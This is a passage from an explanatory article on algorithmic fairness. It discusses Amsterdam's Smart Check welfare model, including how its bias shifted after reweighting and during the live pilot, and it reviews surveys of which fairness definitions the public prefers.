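The false positive share equals the more common false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. According to the figures, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed none. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The city's measure has the practical advantage that it can be calculated by investigating only the people the model flags, while the false positive rate also requires knowing about the people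 it does not flag.

Before using the model on live applications, the city tested it on earlier ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Engineers then reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among past applications labelled as needing investigation, and did the opposite among the rest.

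This nearly equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the share of flags that were wrong then differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and false positive rates differed more between full-time parents and other applicants. The impossibility theorems usually rule out closing all the gaps, but a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs between definitions as mathematically guaranteed. Still, reweighting alone often reduces one violation while increasing another, as Elzayn and Goldin found with other methods.

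From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all new applications, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, but each was about as likely to find a problem as under the old process. The city ended the project that November.

One likely reason for the extra investigations is that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training examples were labelled as needing investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Raising the threshold could have prevented the extra investigations, but not necessarily the new bias, which nobody has fully explained. The labels were also subjective, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. During the pilot, the model completely replaced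 the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that people can only really identify discrimination after it has happened, and that preventing it means addressing its causes. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this. Testing on old applications revealed one bias before it could harm anyone but did not predict the bias that appeared in live use. A city that tries something similar would need to keep measuring bias after launch and be willing to stop, as Amsterdam was.

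### Which definition people prefer

Amsterdam's officials decided that the false positive share mattered most. Researchers have also asked members of the public to choose between definitions. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed participants pairs of algorithms, selecting each pair based on the participant's earlier answers to narrow down which definition best matched their choices. Demographic parity was the best match in scenarios about predicting crime and skin cancer, even when the researchers explained the alternatives. But participants gave accuracy more weight relative to equality when the stakes were high, as in predictions about a life-threatening illness.

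In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) had 502 online participants weigh conflicting definitions of fairness by comparing two models for granting bail. One model was equal across races in one respect and unequal in another, and the second model was the reverse. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but every option had a substantial minority who strongly preferred it. Even when most participants considered a model fair, they did not agree that it was better than a human judge.

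The answers probably vary because the questions draw attention to different harms. A list of decisions shows whether one group got fewer positive ones, but noticing unequal error rates requires comparing each decision with what happened later. A false positive in a bail decision also means someone is jailed needlessly, which makes the error hard to ignore. In medicine, an algorithm that treats groups equally but misses more cancers may seem worse than an unequal one that saves more lives. Someone can therefore prefer different definitions in different situations without being inconsistent.

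Newer studies, such as the 2025 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues described in the section on individual fairness, do not show much more agreement. An institution can still use surveys to learn which rules people are likely to accept, and whether a formula captures a concern that people outside the field recognise. Surveys cannot show that a rule is just, since a majority may prefer a rule that benefits it at a minority's expense. Majority support also does not make incompatible criteria compatible, so if most people want equal error rates and most also want equal predictive values, an institution still has to choose between them.

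A majority can also misjudge what the people affected want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which people who did not receive welfare benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI to make decisions about them, even when they were paid for accurate guesses. Offering a right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly. The research did not cover definitions of fairness, but it is a reason to report welfare applicants' answers separately. Most city residents will never apply for welfare, so an average of everyone's answers would mostly reflect the views of people a system like Smart Check would never score.
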